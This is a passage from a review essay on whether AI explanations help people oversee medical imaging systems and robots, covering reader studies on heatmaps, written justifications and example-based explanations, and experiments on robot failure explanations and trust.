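Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation, on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and that explanations should not be required for clinical use. They accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour.

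The last premise, that clinicians cannot easily judge an explanation for one patient, is the hardest to dispute, but it applies to explanations that reassure the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an odd explanation could instead warn clinicians not to trust the model. In their trial, a single heatmap did contain a useful warning about one patient's score, so individual explanations can have some value. But most of the harm from the biased model remained when clinicians had this warning, which supports the premise.

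Validation would have caught the age bias easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set includes 200 patients aged 80 or over, of whom 60 have pneumonia. The biased model flags all 200, so 140 of its flags are wrong. A developer who breaks the results down by age will see these errors without a heatmap. A breakdown by BMI would expose the BMI bias in the same way, but the filter bias would show up only if somebody had recorded which X-rays were filtered.

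Explanations could help the developer here by suggesting what to check. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends combining explanations from many cases and treating an unusually large influence of age, race or gender as a possible sign of bias. It also cautions that the same features may contribute most to both correct and incorrect predictions.

### Understanding, accuracy and justification

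*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* replies that explanations can give clinicians a functional understanding of a model, including the ability to predict how its output would change if the input changed. It cites an experiment in which explanations improved this ability.

A clinician with a functional understanding of the age-biased model would predict that it gives any other 80-year-old a high pneumonia score, even one with healthy lungs. Jabbour and colleagues did not ask participants for such predictions, so their trial does not rule out that the heatmaps improved understanding. Any improvement had little effect on the diagnoses. Participants may not have been able to learn the model's rule from only three biased predictions.

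The defence also claims that explanations make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate under some conditions, which the trial does not contradict. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. With heatmaps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is direct evidence that heatmaps can help specialists catch errors, at least when the finding has a definite location.

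Team accuracy can rise without anyone catching more of the model's errors. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's cases get biased predictions and the rest get standard ones. If we take the trial's estimates at face value, clinicians with heatmaps would gain about 3.1 percentage points over their baseline accuracy (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1), and clinicians shown predictions alone would gain about 1.5. Most of the difference comes from the cases with standard predictions. Heatmaps could therefore double the hospital's measured benefit from AI while its clinicians still followed many of the biased predictions.

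A study can miss this problem if the AI is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. Its result shows that explanations can persuade people to follow correct advice, but the same persuasiveness could be harmful when the advice is wrong.

The remaining claim is that a heatmap can help a clinician justify her decision when combined with information about the system's reliability and known weaknesses. In the trial, the age-biased model's heatmap highlighted bones, so a clinician who cited it in support of pneumonia would have been citing irrelevant evidence. A note that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 would have been far more useful, and she could have used it without the heatmap.

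The paper also describes a related problem, which is that the justification given for a decision may not be the real reason for it. A manager might reject a proposal by citing the budget when he actually fears for his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but he would still reject the proposal if the money were available. Similarly, if a heatmap does not reflect what produced the score, a clinician can't use it to work out when the score would change.

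To reduce overreliance, the defence recommends making clinicians wait 30 seconds, or commit to their own judgement, before they see the AI's advice. A clinician who had already written "heart failure, no pneumonia" would at least have to notice that the model's diagnosis differed from hers. The follow-up study did not test this recommendation, since clinicians saw the AI's predictions before recording their own assessment.

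### Training and explanations in words

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that users often misread explanations, but see this as a reason to train them. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody thinks this is a good reason to abandon significance tests, and that hospitals already restrict radiography machines to trained specialists. This is a reasonable response to the trial, in which most participants had no experience of decision support tools, but testing it would require a similar trial with trained clinicians.

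They also argue that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, we do not know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so if an explanation lists BMI and glucose as the main reasons for an output, a clinician can consider whether those reasons make sense.

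An explanation that named BMI might not have exposed the trial's heart failure bias, even though it would have been accurate and easy to read. Obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a clinician might well have considered BMI a good reason for a high score. To recognise the flaw, she would also need to know that the model gave every patient with a BMI of 30 or more a high score, regardless of the rest of their record.

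Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians who check individual explanations could report possible problems, which would help reveal faults in the model as a whole. If a clinician reported an odd heatmap, an auditor could then investigate whether the model treats all patients over 80 alike. The clinician would not have to work out the cause herself, but she would still have to recognise that a heatmap over the collar bones is worth reporting.

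## Reader studies in which explanations are right, wrong or of different kinds

In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body. Errors are harder to spot when a wrong answer comes with a sensible explanation, or a right answer with a poor one. Several research groups have tested these combinations in reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images with different kinds of AI support. A useful explanation helps clinicians reject wrong outputs without making them reject right ones.

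### Why average accuracy is not enough

Many reader studies report how often clinicians were right on average, but this figure depends heavily on how often the AI was right. Suppose an AI states whether a finding is present, and a clinician accepts or rejects the statement. Let $p$ be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, $a$ the share of right outputs that she accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. Then

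$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

In an invented example, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the clinician accepts 90% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 63% + 15% = 78%. Now she sees explanations that only make her more inclined to agree, so she accepts 95% of the right outputs and 55% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 80%. In a trial that reported only average accuracy, this would count as a success, although she now catches fewer of the AI's errors. The outputs she accepts are also slightly less likely to be right than before (80.1% instead of 80.8%).

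The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. A clinician who accepts every output of an AI that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without providing any oversight.

A trial of oversight therefore has to report $a$ and $b$ separately. Ideally, the same clinicians would also judge the same images without AI. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether they accepted a wrong output because they relied on the AI too much or because the image would have misled them anyway.

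### Text, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reported results for right and wrong advice separately. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

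Each participant judged 20 films in each of four conditions:

- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the suggestion with a written explanation
- the suggestion with both

The order of the conditions was random. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

The written explanations came from a text generator attached to the classifier. It was trained on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to the evidence for it. Its input included both the encoded image and the classifier's suggestion, so it generated a justification for a label that was already fixed. If the classifier wrongly suggested pneumonia, the generator would presumably describe evidence for pneumonia in the words radiologists use when they have seen that evidence.

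Three radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. These ratings are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. An explanation for a wrong suggestion could still get a high rating if it pointed out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding.

Kayser and colleagues had 160 films rated and chose 80 of them so that the ratings were spread as evenly as possible. Splitting the explanations at the median rating gave four cells:

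| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation rated high** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Explanation rated low** | Confusing | Revealing |

A convincing explanation gives the clinician a good reason to accept the AI's suggestion when it is right, but also encourages her to accept it when it is wrong. If the explanation instead reveals a flaw, she has a reason to reject a wrong suggestion but may be led to reject a right one.

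### What the explanations did to reliance

Across all films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than with both text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. When the text for a wrong suggestion had a high rating, they agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation.

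The same tendency to agree helped participants when the AI's suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text alone than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points higher than with the combination. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other types of explanation. Text alone therefore seems to have made them more likely to agree with the AI without making them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

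A small gain on right suggestions can hide this harm. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, a gain of about 3.1 points on the right ones cancels a loss of 7.3 points on the wrong ones. If an AI were right 95% of the time and the text had the same two effects, average accuracy would rise by about 2.6 points. A hospital that tracked only the average would conclude that the text had improved its clinicians' judgement.

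Heatmaps seem to have been better than written explanations at alerting participants to wrong suggestions. When participants rightly rejected a suggestion, they tended to find the heatmap more useful the lower the radiologists had rated it. Written explanations showed no such pattern. A coloured patch in an irrelevant place may be easier to notice than a wrong detail in a fluent sentence. But heatmaps could also mislead participants, whose accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the quality of the heatmap did not match the correctness of the suggestion.

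The combination of text and heatmap did best when quality and correctness matched, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone. The combination still gave a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, although some of the study's other effects were no longer significant.

A hospital can't arrange to show only matching explanations, because it would have to know in advance which suggestions were right. Its clinicians would benefit only if a good explanation were much more likely when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong (a likelihood ratio well above 1). The ratings correlated strongly with correctness in this study, but the films were chosen to give a wide spread of ratings, so the mix in a clinic would be different.

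Participants also spent no longer on a film when the explanation was poor. They took an average of 36.0 seconds per film without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

### Wrong suggestions shown to specialists

Radiologists also follow wrong advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists scored both breasts in 15 mammograms on a five-step scale of suspicion. The researchers invented the AI's 30 suggestions, one for each breast, and made 8 of them wrong, mostly by one step. Radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

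One group saw only the suggestions, and a second could also open a heatmap. A third could open a heatmap and a chart showing how much features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly contributed. The three groups' errors did not differ significantly. In a parallel experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses or both, which also made no significant difference.

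The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where heatmaps were available, but opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence about maps computed from a real model. With the radiologists divided into seven groups of about 13, the two experiments could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

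The 72% error rate with wrong suggestions may overstate how often radiologists accepted them, because on a five-step scale a radiologist can reject a wrong score and choose another wrong one. The study also had no group that scored the same mammograms without AI, so some of these cases may just have been difficult. Overall, the radiologists were right 64% of the time, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

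*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include a baseline without AI. Its analysis covered five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The AI results were again invented, and 12 were wrong.

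In the first session, the radiologists had no AI. In two others, they saw the AI's verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", and the researchers told them that it would stay in the patient's record in one session and be deleted in the other. In the last session, the verdict would stay in the record, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the verdict was "abnormal". The table shows the radiologists' errors on the 12 films for which the AI was wrong.

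| Condition | Cancers missed when AI said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists hardly ever missed these cancers without AI but missed up to a third of them with it, which shows that they relied on it too much.

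The box significantly reduced missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7%. This is odd, because the AI had called those films normal, so they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other films saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the films without one. Practice may also explain the reduction, since the session with boxes always came last and the radiologists were seeing the films for the fourth time. The result rests on only four films and five readers, or 20 decisions per condition, so the difference amounts to two or three decisions.

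When the AI wrongly called a film abnormal, the radiologists did see a box, which marked an area without a tumour. The rate of unneeded follow-ups fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The rate was also 80.5% when radiologists were told that the AI result would be deleted.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tried to separate the effect of an AI's heatmap from that of its diagnosis. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and radiography students, who judged whether anything was wrong. The participants then saw the AI's heatmap and judged again, and finally saw its diagnosis and stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

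| | No AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly, but not statistically significantly. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy, which rose again once participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Seeing the heatmap before the diagnosis may have made it harder to interpret. Many participants also used a mobile phone, on which fine fractures are hard to see.

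### Local and global explanations

All the heatmaps and boxes in these studies were local explanations, meaning each explained a single output. A global explanation describes how the model works in general. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that health professionals care more about local explanations than global ones.

Prinster and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2024) tested local and global explanations with physicians reading chest X-rays. The local explanation marked the relevant area on the film, and the global one showed similar images from earlier cases. When the AI's advice was right, physicians were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones. But they also sided with the AI more quickly when given local explanations, whether or not the advice was right. A mark on the film may therefore reassure physicians before they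 have checked the advice.

Local and global explanations can also expose different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes interviews about an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Local explanations let users check individual lesions, but not how the AI arrived at a stage. Global explanations, which were more abstract, lowered users' confidence when they detected errors in the AI's overall decision-making, as an overseer's confidence should fall in that case. However, users found them hard to interpret, and they often undermined users' trust. Users put the most trust in explanations that followed clinical reasoning.

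### What clinicians like and what they decide

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Thirty-seven studies used heatmaps or other methods that assign importance to parts of the input. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome and how many found that explanations improved it.

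| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as rejecting wrong outputs | 6 | 2 |

The encouraging figure for diagnostic decisions includes studies that credit the explanation with the benefit of the AI itself. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI's prediction (87.7%), and then with a heatmap as well (88.5%). Ud Din and colleagues count this study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 points came when the surgeons were given the prediction, and the 0.8-point gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

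The neurosurgeons changed some decisions because of the heatmaps, and 31% of those changes were for the worse. The small difference in average accuracy therefore reflects both good and bad changes. To judge whether the heatmaps improved oversight, we would need to know how many of the good changes corrected an error by the AI.

Heatmaps did no better in other studies with a low risk of bias. In one, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work, and it did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations grew more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps improve clinicians' opinions of AI more reliably than their decisions. They could not pool the results statistically because the studies differed too much in tasks and measures.

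*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found the same gap between opinions and decisions in a survey of 33 doctors and medical students, which compared eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. 88% of participants thought it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, and the highest ratings went to a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report. But across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, and even the favourite combination led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses.

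Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses in the survey. This is weak evidence against them, because participants saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis with each method. A method could do badly just because its wrong diagnosis happened to be believable.

Kayser and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their participants saw many films in each condition. On average, participants ranked text alone highest, although it was the explanation with which they were worst at rejecting wrong suggestions. They ranked heatmaps alone lowest, below no explanation. They also believed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, but the two were equally accurate.

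### Similar cases and named concepts

Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations by example and by concept. These may suit doctors better because doctors already compare new patients with earlier ones and describe images using named signs.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested explanations by example at the University of Oxford. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated a fetus's age by eye from ultrasound images of its head, which sonographers normally measure. The AI was adapted from ProtoPNet, the prototype network, and its explanations showed the most important matches with its training images.

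Without AI, the clinicians' estimates were off by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the error to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this second reduction was not statistically significant. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days.

The team measured how far clinicians followed the AI by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{AI's estimate}}$$

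If a clinician first estimates 24 weeks, the AI estimates 28 and she then settles on 27, the weight she gives the AI's estimate is 0.75. The average weight rose from 0.65 to 0.71 with explanations, but the increase was not significant.

Because this measure does not show whether she was right to follow the AI, Nicolson and colleagues also compared her first estimate with the AI's. If the AI was closer to the truth and she did not move towards it, they counted the case as under-reliance. If her first estimate was at least as close and she moved towards the AI, they counted it as over-reliance. They counted all other cases as appropriate reliance, which made up 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

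The share of appropriate reliance has the same weakness as average accuracy. The AI was much better than the clinicians at this task, so someone who always moved towards its estimate would usually count as relying on it appropriately. The separate figures are more informative. With explanations, clinicians ignored advice that was better than their own estimate more often than they followed advice that was worse, so too little reliance was the more common error, at least for this AI.

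The effect of explanations also varied widely between clinicians, which the averages do not show. Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, so their opinions were a reasonable guide in this study. One participant complained that the matching areas "often bore no relationship to the test image".

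The evidence for explanations by concept is also mixed. Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists an AI for diagnosing melanoma that named the features behind its diagnosis and showed where they were on the skin. The explanations did not make the dermatologists more accurate than they were with the AI's diagnosis alone. They did increase the dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, though greater confidence is an improvement only if it rises mainly for correct diagnoses.

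Ud Din and colleagues review a study of six clinicians in which explanations by concept and by prototype increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. They discuss this result under heatmap-like methods, which makes those methods look more different from the alternatives than they are. The strongest study of example-based explanations in their review, with 118 participants, found that people preferred altered images showing what would change the AI's answer. But the participants were not experts, and the advantages that the review reports are in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

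The comparison on prostate MRI is more direct, though also small. Ten radiologists found heatmap-like explanations untrustworthy and hard to understand, and a companion study found that such explanations did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations for the same task scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in design, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason their results differed.

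Explanations clearly improved safety in only two of the studies in the review, and in both they forced clinicians to make a comparison. In one, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single answer with its justification. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The comparison may explain the improvement, since a clinician who sees arguments on both sides can't just agree with the explanation. This is worth testing in a larger trial that separately measures how often clinicians accept right and wrong outputs.

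## Robots that explain their actions and failures

Someone who oversees a robot watches it act and often sees within seconds whether it succeeded, whereas a clinician in a reader study judges a still image and usually does not find out whether she was right. The robot can also record its sensor readings and the actions it attempted. The visible outcome and the record make the robot's explanations easier to check, but the operator may have to intervene before she has time to read one.

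### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles and tested which explanations made people trust it. Some bottles had safety locks, so the robot had to push or pinch the cap before twisting it. Video does not show how hard a hand is pressing, so the human demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors. They gave 64 demonstrations on three bottles.

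The robot chose its actions using two components. The symbolic planner was a grammar learned from the demonstrations. It described the orders in which actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull can follow one another, and used the actions so far to predict the next one. The haptic model was a neural network that converted the forces on the robot's gripper into the equivalent state of a human hand, then predicted what a human demonstrator would have done next. It responded to those forces but did not plan several steps ahead.

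A third program combined the two and picked the most probable next action:

$$a^{*}_{t+1} = \arg\max_{a_{t+1}}\; p(a_{t+1} \mid a_{0:t}, f_t, G)$$

Here $a_{0:t}$ is the sequence of actions so far, $f_t$ is the current force reading and $G$ is the grammar. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) includes a small example in which the robot has just grasped the cap. The grammar alone gives pushing a value of 0.6 and pinching 0.4. Once the program includes the sensor data, pushing has a value of 0.060 and pinching 0.119, so the data must have favoured pinching by about three to one.

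The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with each version of the software. Two of the bottles were new to it. The version that combined the planner and the haptic model succeeded significantly more often than either component alone. The two components did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.72), but the haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle that required a pinch and worse on the new bottles.

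### Which explanations people trusted

Edmonds and colleagues then showed 150 students one video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to. A group of 30 saw only the videos. Three other groups also saw a panel that showed the planner's choices as they happened, the forces on the gripper, or both. After each video, the last group read a short text written by the researchers about why the robot had succeeded or failed.

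On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Explanation | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
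| Planner only | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces only | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Both groups that saw the planner trusted the robot significantly more than the group that got no explanation, but the group that saw only forces did not. Edmonds and colleagues concluded that explaining the components that contribute most to performance does not necessarily foster the most trust.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it sounds. The haptic model contributed more than the planner only on the harder task, and the 6-point difference in trust between the planner and forces groups was not statistically significant. The study better supports the claim that a component can be important to a robot's performance without its display measurably raising trust. The analysis also left out 13 recruits who did not understand the force display, so such a display might do even worse with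 ordinary users.

The trust ratings also do not show whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement. All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so an accurate rating would have been the same for everyone. The planner display raised the average rating by about 10 points, but the study did not compare the ratings with the robot's actual success rate. An operator who trusts a robot more than its success rate justifies may stop watching it too soon.

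### Predicting what the robot will do next

Predictions are a better test of understanding because they have a right answer. They are also useful to an overseer, who can notice that a robot is doing something unusual only if she knows what it usually does.

The results of Edmonds and colleagues suggest that trusting a robot is different from being able to predict its behavior, although they treated prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust. Students who read the text summary predicted the robot's behavior significantly better than those without an explanation, but did not trust it more. This is reasonable, since someone can understand a robot well enough to predict that it will fail.

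The prediction test was fairly easy because the robot opened the same bottle as before, so a student could do well by remembering the sequence of actions. The test also used only a successful attempt, so it did not measure whether students could foresee a failure, which is what an operator most needs to do.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested participants on new situations instead. The 39 participants learned the policies of two simulated robots (the rules that determine what each robot does in any situation). One robot delivered a package on a small grid, where each move carried a penalty and crossing mud added another. Participants watched demonstrations, then drew the route they expected the robot to take on grids they had not seen.

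Narayan scored whether each route was the best one and, if not, how much worse it was, a measure called regret. If the robot's route would earn 6 points and the participant's route 4, the regret is 2. Regret distinguishes a participant who slightly misjudges the penalty for mud from one who has not understood the task.

During training, the control group only predicted routes, while a second group also explained its reasoning. A third saw a wrong route, based on a mistake common among earlier learners, and had to explain and correct it. Narayan expected the third group to do best, as pupils often do in mathematics lessons that use this method, but the data supported none of her six hypotheses. In a second test about a day later, the two groups that gave explanations had improved slightly and the control group had got slightly worse. The thesis presents this as better retention, but the differences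 were not statistically significant, and only 30 people took the second test.

Participants who reasoned mostly about penalties and rewards predicted the robot better than most of those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. The more accurate participants may have been better at such puzzles anyway. Still, the result suggests that an operator needs to learn what the robot is trading off, such as speed against distance from people, because examples of its behaviour cannot cover every situation.

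### Trust after a refusal

A single rating after two videos also cannot show how trust develops as people work with a robot. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that an explanation affected supervisors' trust at first, but after several trials those with and without one trusted the robot equally. This change appeared only in a dual-task test, in which supervisors have other work to do besides watching the robot, and not in their survey answers. Ratings like those of Edmonds and colleagues may therefore miss changes that affect how closely people supervise.

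In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked players' trust in a robot teammate during a 20-minute firefighting game. Each of the 38 players searched a building with the robot and needed its help with some fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds. It was helping someone else out of the building, but the player could not see this. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy", and the other half received the real reason.

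The reason did little to limit the initial loss of trust. On a scale of 1 to 10, average trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74 with the reason and from 8.11 to 4.26 without it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.89 with the reason but only to 6.21 without it. The benefit was smaller on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where trust fell by an average of 5.8 points with the reason and 6.4 without it.

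The reason was true, but the players could not check it. A robot stuck behind a door could have sent the same message, and trust would presumably have recovered just as well. The experiment therefore shows that a good reason can repair trust, but not that people can tell a true reason from a false one.

### What a failure explanation should contain

An operator whose robot has stopped needs an explanation that helps her get it working again. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what such an explanation should include. A simulated robot had to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, including the object being missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects.

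The participants were 70 people without specialist knowledge, recruited online. Each first judged six failures without any explanation, then twelve more in one of five conditions:

- no explanation
- the failed action: the robot could not find the object
- the failed action and its context: it could not find the object because something was hiding it
- the failed action and the last successful one: it finished scanning but could not find the object
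- all three pieces of information

For each failure, participants identified the cause and chose a remedy. Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved from the first six failures to the next twelve, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false alarms.

Participants identified causes better when explanations included context than when they received no explanation (p = 0.001) or explanations without context (p = 0.014). This is not very surprising, because an explanation with context more or less states the cause. Choosing a remedy is a more interesting test, since participants had to work out what to do. Compared with no explanation, they also did better on this when explanations included context (p = 0.007) or mentioned the last successful action (p = 0.006), although the overall tests for the two kinds of information were not significant.

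The full explanation was especially useful for faults inside the robot's hardware or software. A person cannot see a failed controller the way they can see a box blocking the milk carton.

Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write full explanations from the robot's state. After training on kitchen scenes, ten versions of the network produced exactly the right explanation for an average of 82% of failures in a simulated office. The network often confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others.

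In a second study with 41 people, the network's explanations helped participants identify causes about as much as the handwritten ones did. The improvement in choosing remedies was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study used the best of the ten versions of the network, chosen by performance on the same office scenes, so the network would probably do worse in a new building. The study also did not report separate results for wrong explanations.

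### Trying the remedy

An operator can often discover that an explanation is wrong by acting on it. If the robot reports that a box is hiding the milk carton, she can move the box and restart the task. Das and colleagues did not test how well this works, because participants in their experiments only selected remedies from a list, but the likelihood ratio shows what an operator could learn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a robot's failure explanations are right. The remedy an explanation suggests works 90% of the time when the explanation is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If an operator tries the remedy and it works, the probability that the explanation was right rises to 97% (a likelihood ratio of 9). If it does not work, the probability falls to 31%, and the operator should look for another cause.

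A radiologist can seldom check a diagnosis by acting on it and observing the result. If she accepts a pneumonia flag and the patient receives antibiotics, the result takes days and may be ambiguous, because some patients recover without antibiotics and others have pneumonia that does not respond to them. She also cannot return the patient to the same state and try something else, as an operator can with a robot and a milk carton.

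The test is informative only if the remedy would fail when the explanation is wrong. If the robot reports that the carton is too far away, the operator might move it to an empty spot closer to the robot. This would also solve the problem if the carton had been too close to other objects. Because the move is equally likely to work under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1), she learns nothing about the cause, and the same fault may surprise her later. She would learn more by moving the carton and the objects around it closer to the robot without changing the spacing between them.

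Some remedies are too dangerous to try or beyond the operator's skill, and Das and colleagues deliberately excluded failures such as complex hardware faults.

### Checking an explanation against the logs

Engineers can also check a robot's explanation against its logs, without moving the robot or anything around it. If the robot reports that an obstacle blocked its path, they can look up what the laser scanner measured at that moment. This is easiest when the robot has separate modules for planning, navigation and speech, because each module records what it received and did.

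*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to generate the explanations themselves. It gives each module of a home-assistance robot its own explainer. The navigation explainer is a language model that reads the navigation logs. The explainer for asking people for help is a causal model that works out what would have needed to be different for the robot to succeed. When someone asks why the robot did something, a selector checks whether any module failed and, if so, passes the question to that module's explainer. If none failed, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

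The team tested the system in 20 situations, most of which they created by changing the robot's settings, blocking its way or giving it a faulty plan. They therefore knew the true cause, just as researchers who plant a shortcut in X-rays know what an explanation should reveal. They varied the tasks and questions to get 180 explanations from each method. The table compares HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and merged the answers.

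| Measure | HEXAR | One model, all logs | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with no false statement | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to produce | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The merged explanations usually included the true cause but often added a fault that did not exist. In one test, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. The merged explanation listed both the charger and an error in the robot's plan. More information from the logs can therefore make an explanation worse, since an operator who believed this one would have unplugged the robot and then searched for a planning error.

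These figures measure something close to faithfulness, which is difficult to measure for heatmaps because nobody knows in advance which regions a model relied on. But they may overstate performance in everyday use. The navigation explainer was given a long list of example failures visible in the logs, and some failures in a real home will not be on that list. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and no users took part, so we do not know whether people would notice the 7% of explanations that contained false statements.

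A log can also be wrong about the world. If a robot misjudges its position, its log will record the wrong location, and an explanation based on that log will repeat the error. Overseers would need an independent record, such as footage from a wall camera, to detect it.

Love and colleagues also point out that some newer robots use a single neural network to turn sensor data almost directly into motor signals. Such a robot still records its sensor readings and movements, but it has no separate planning or navigation module whose records could confirm a stated reason, even if the network writes that reason out before acting.

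### Seconds to intervene

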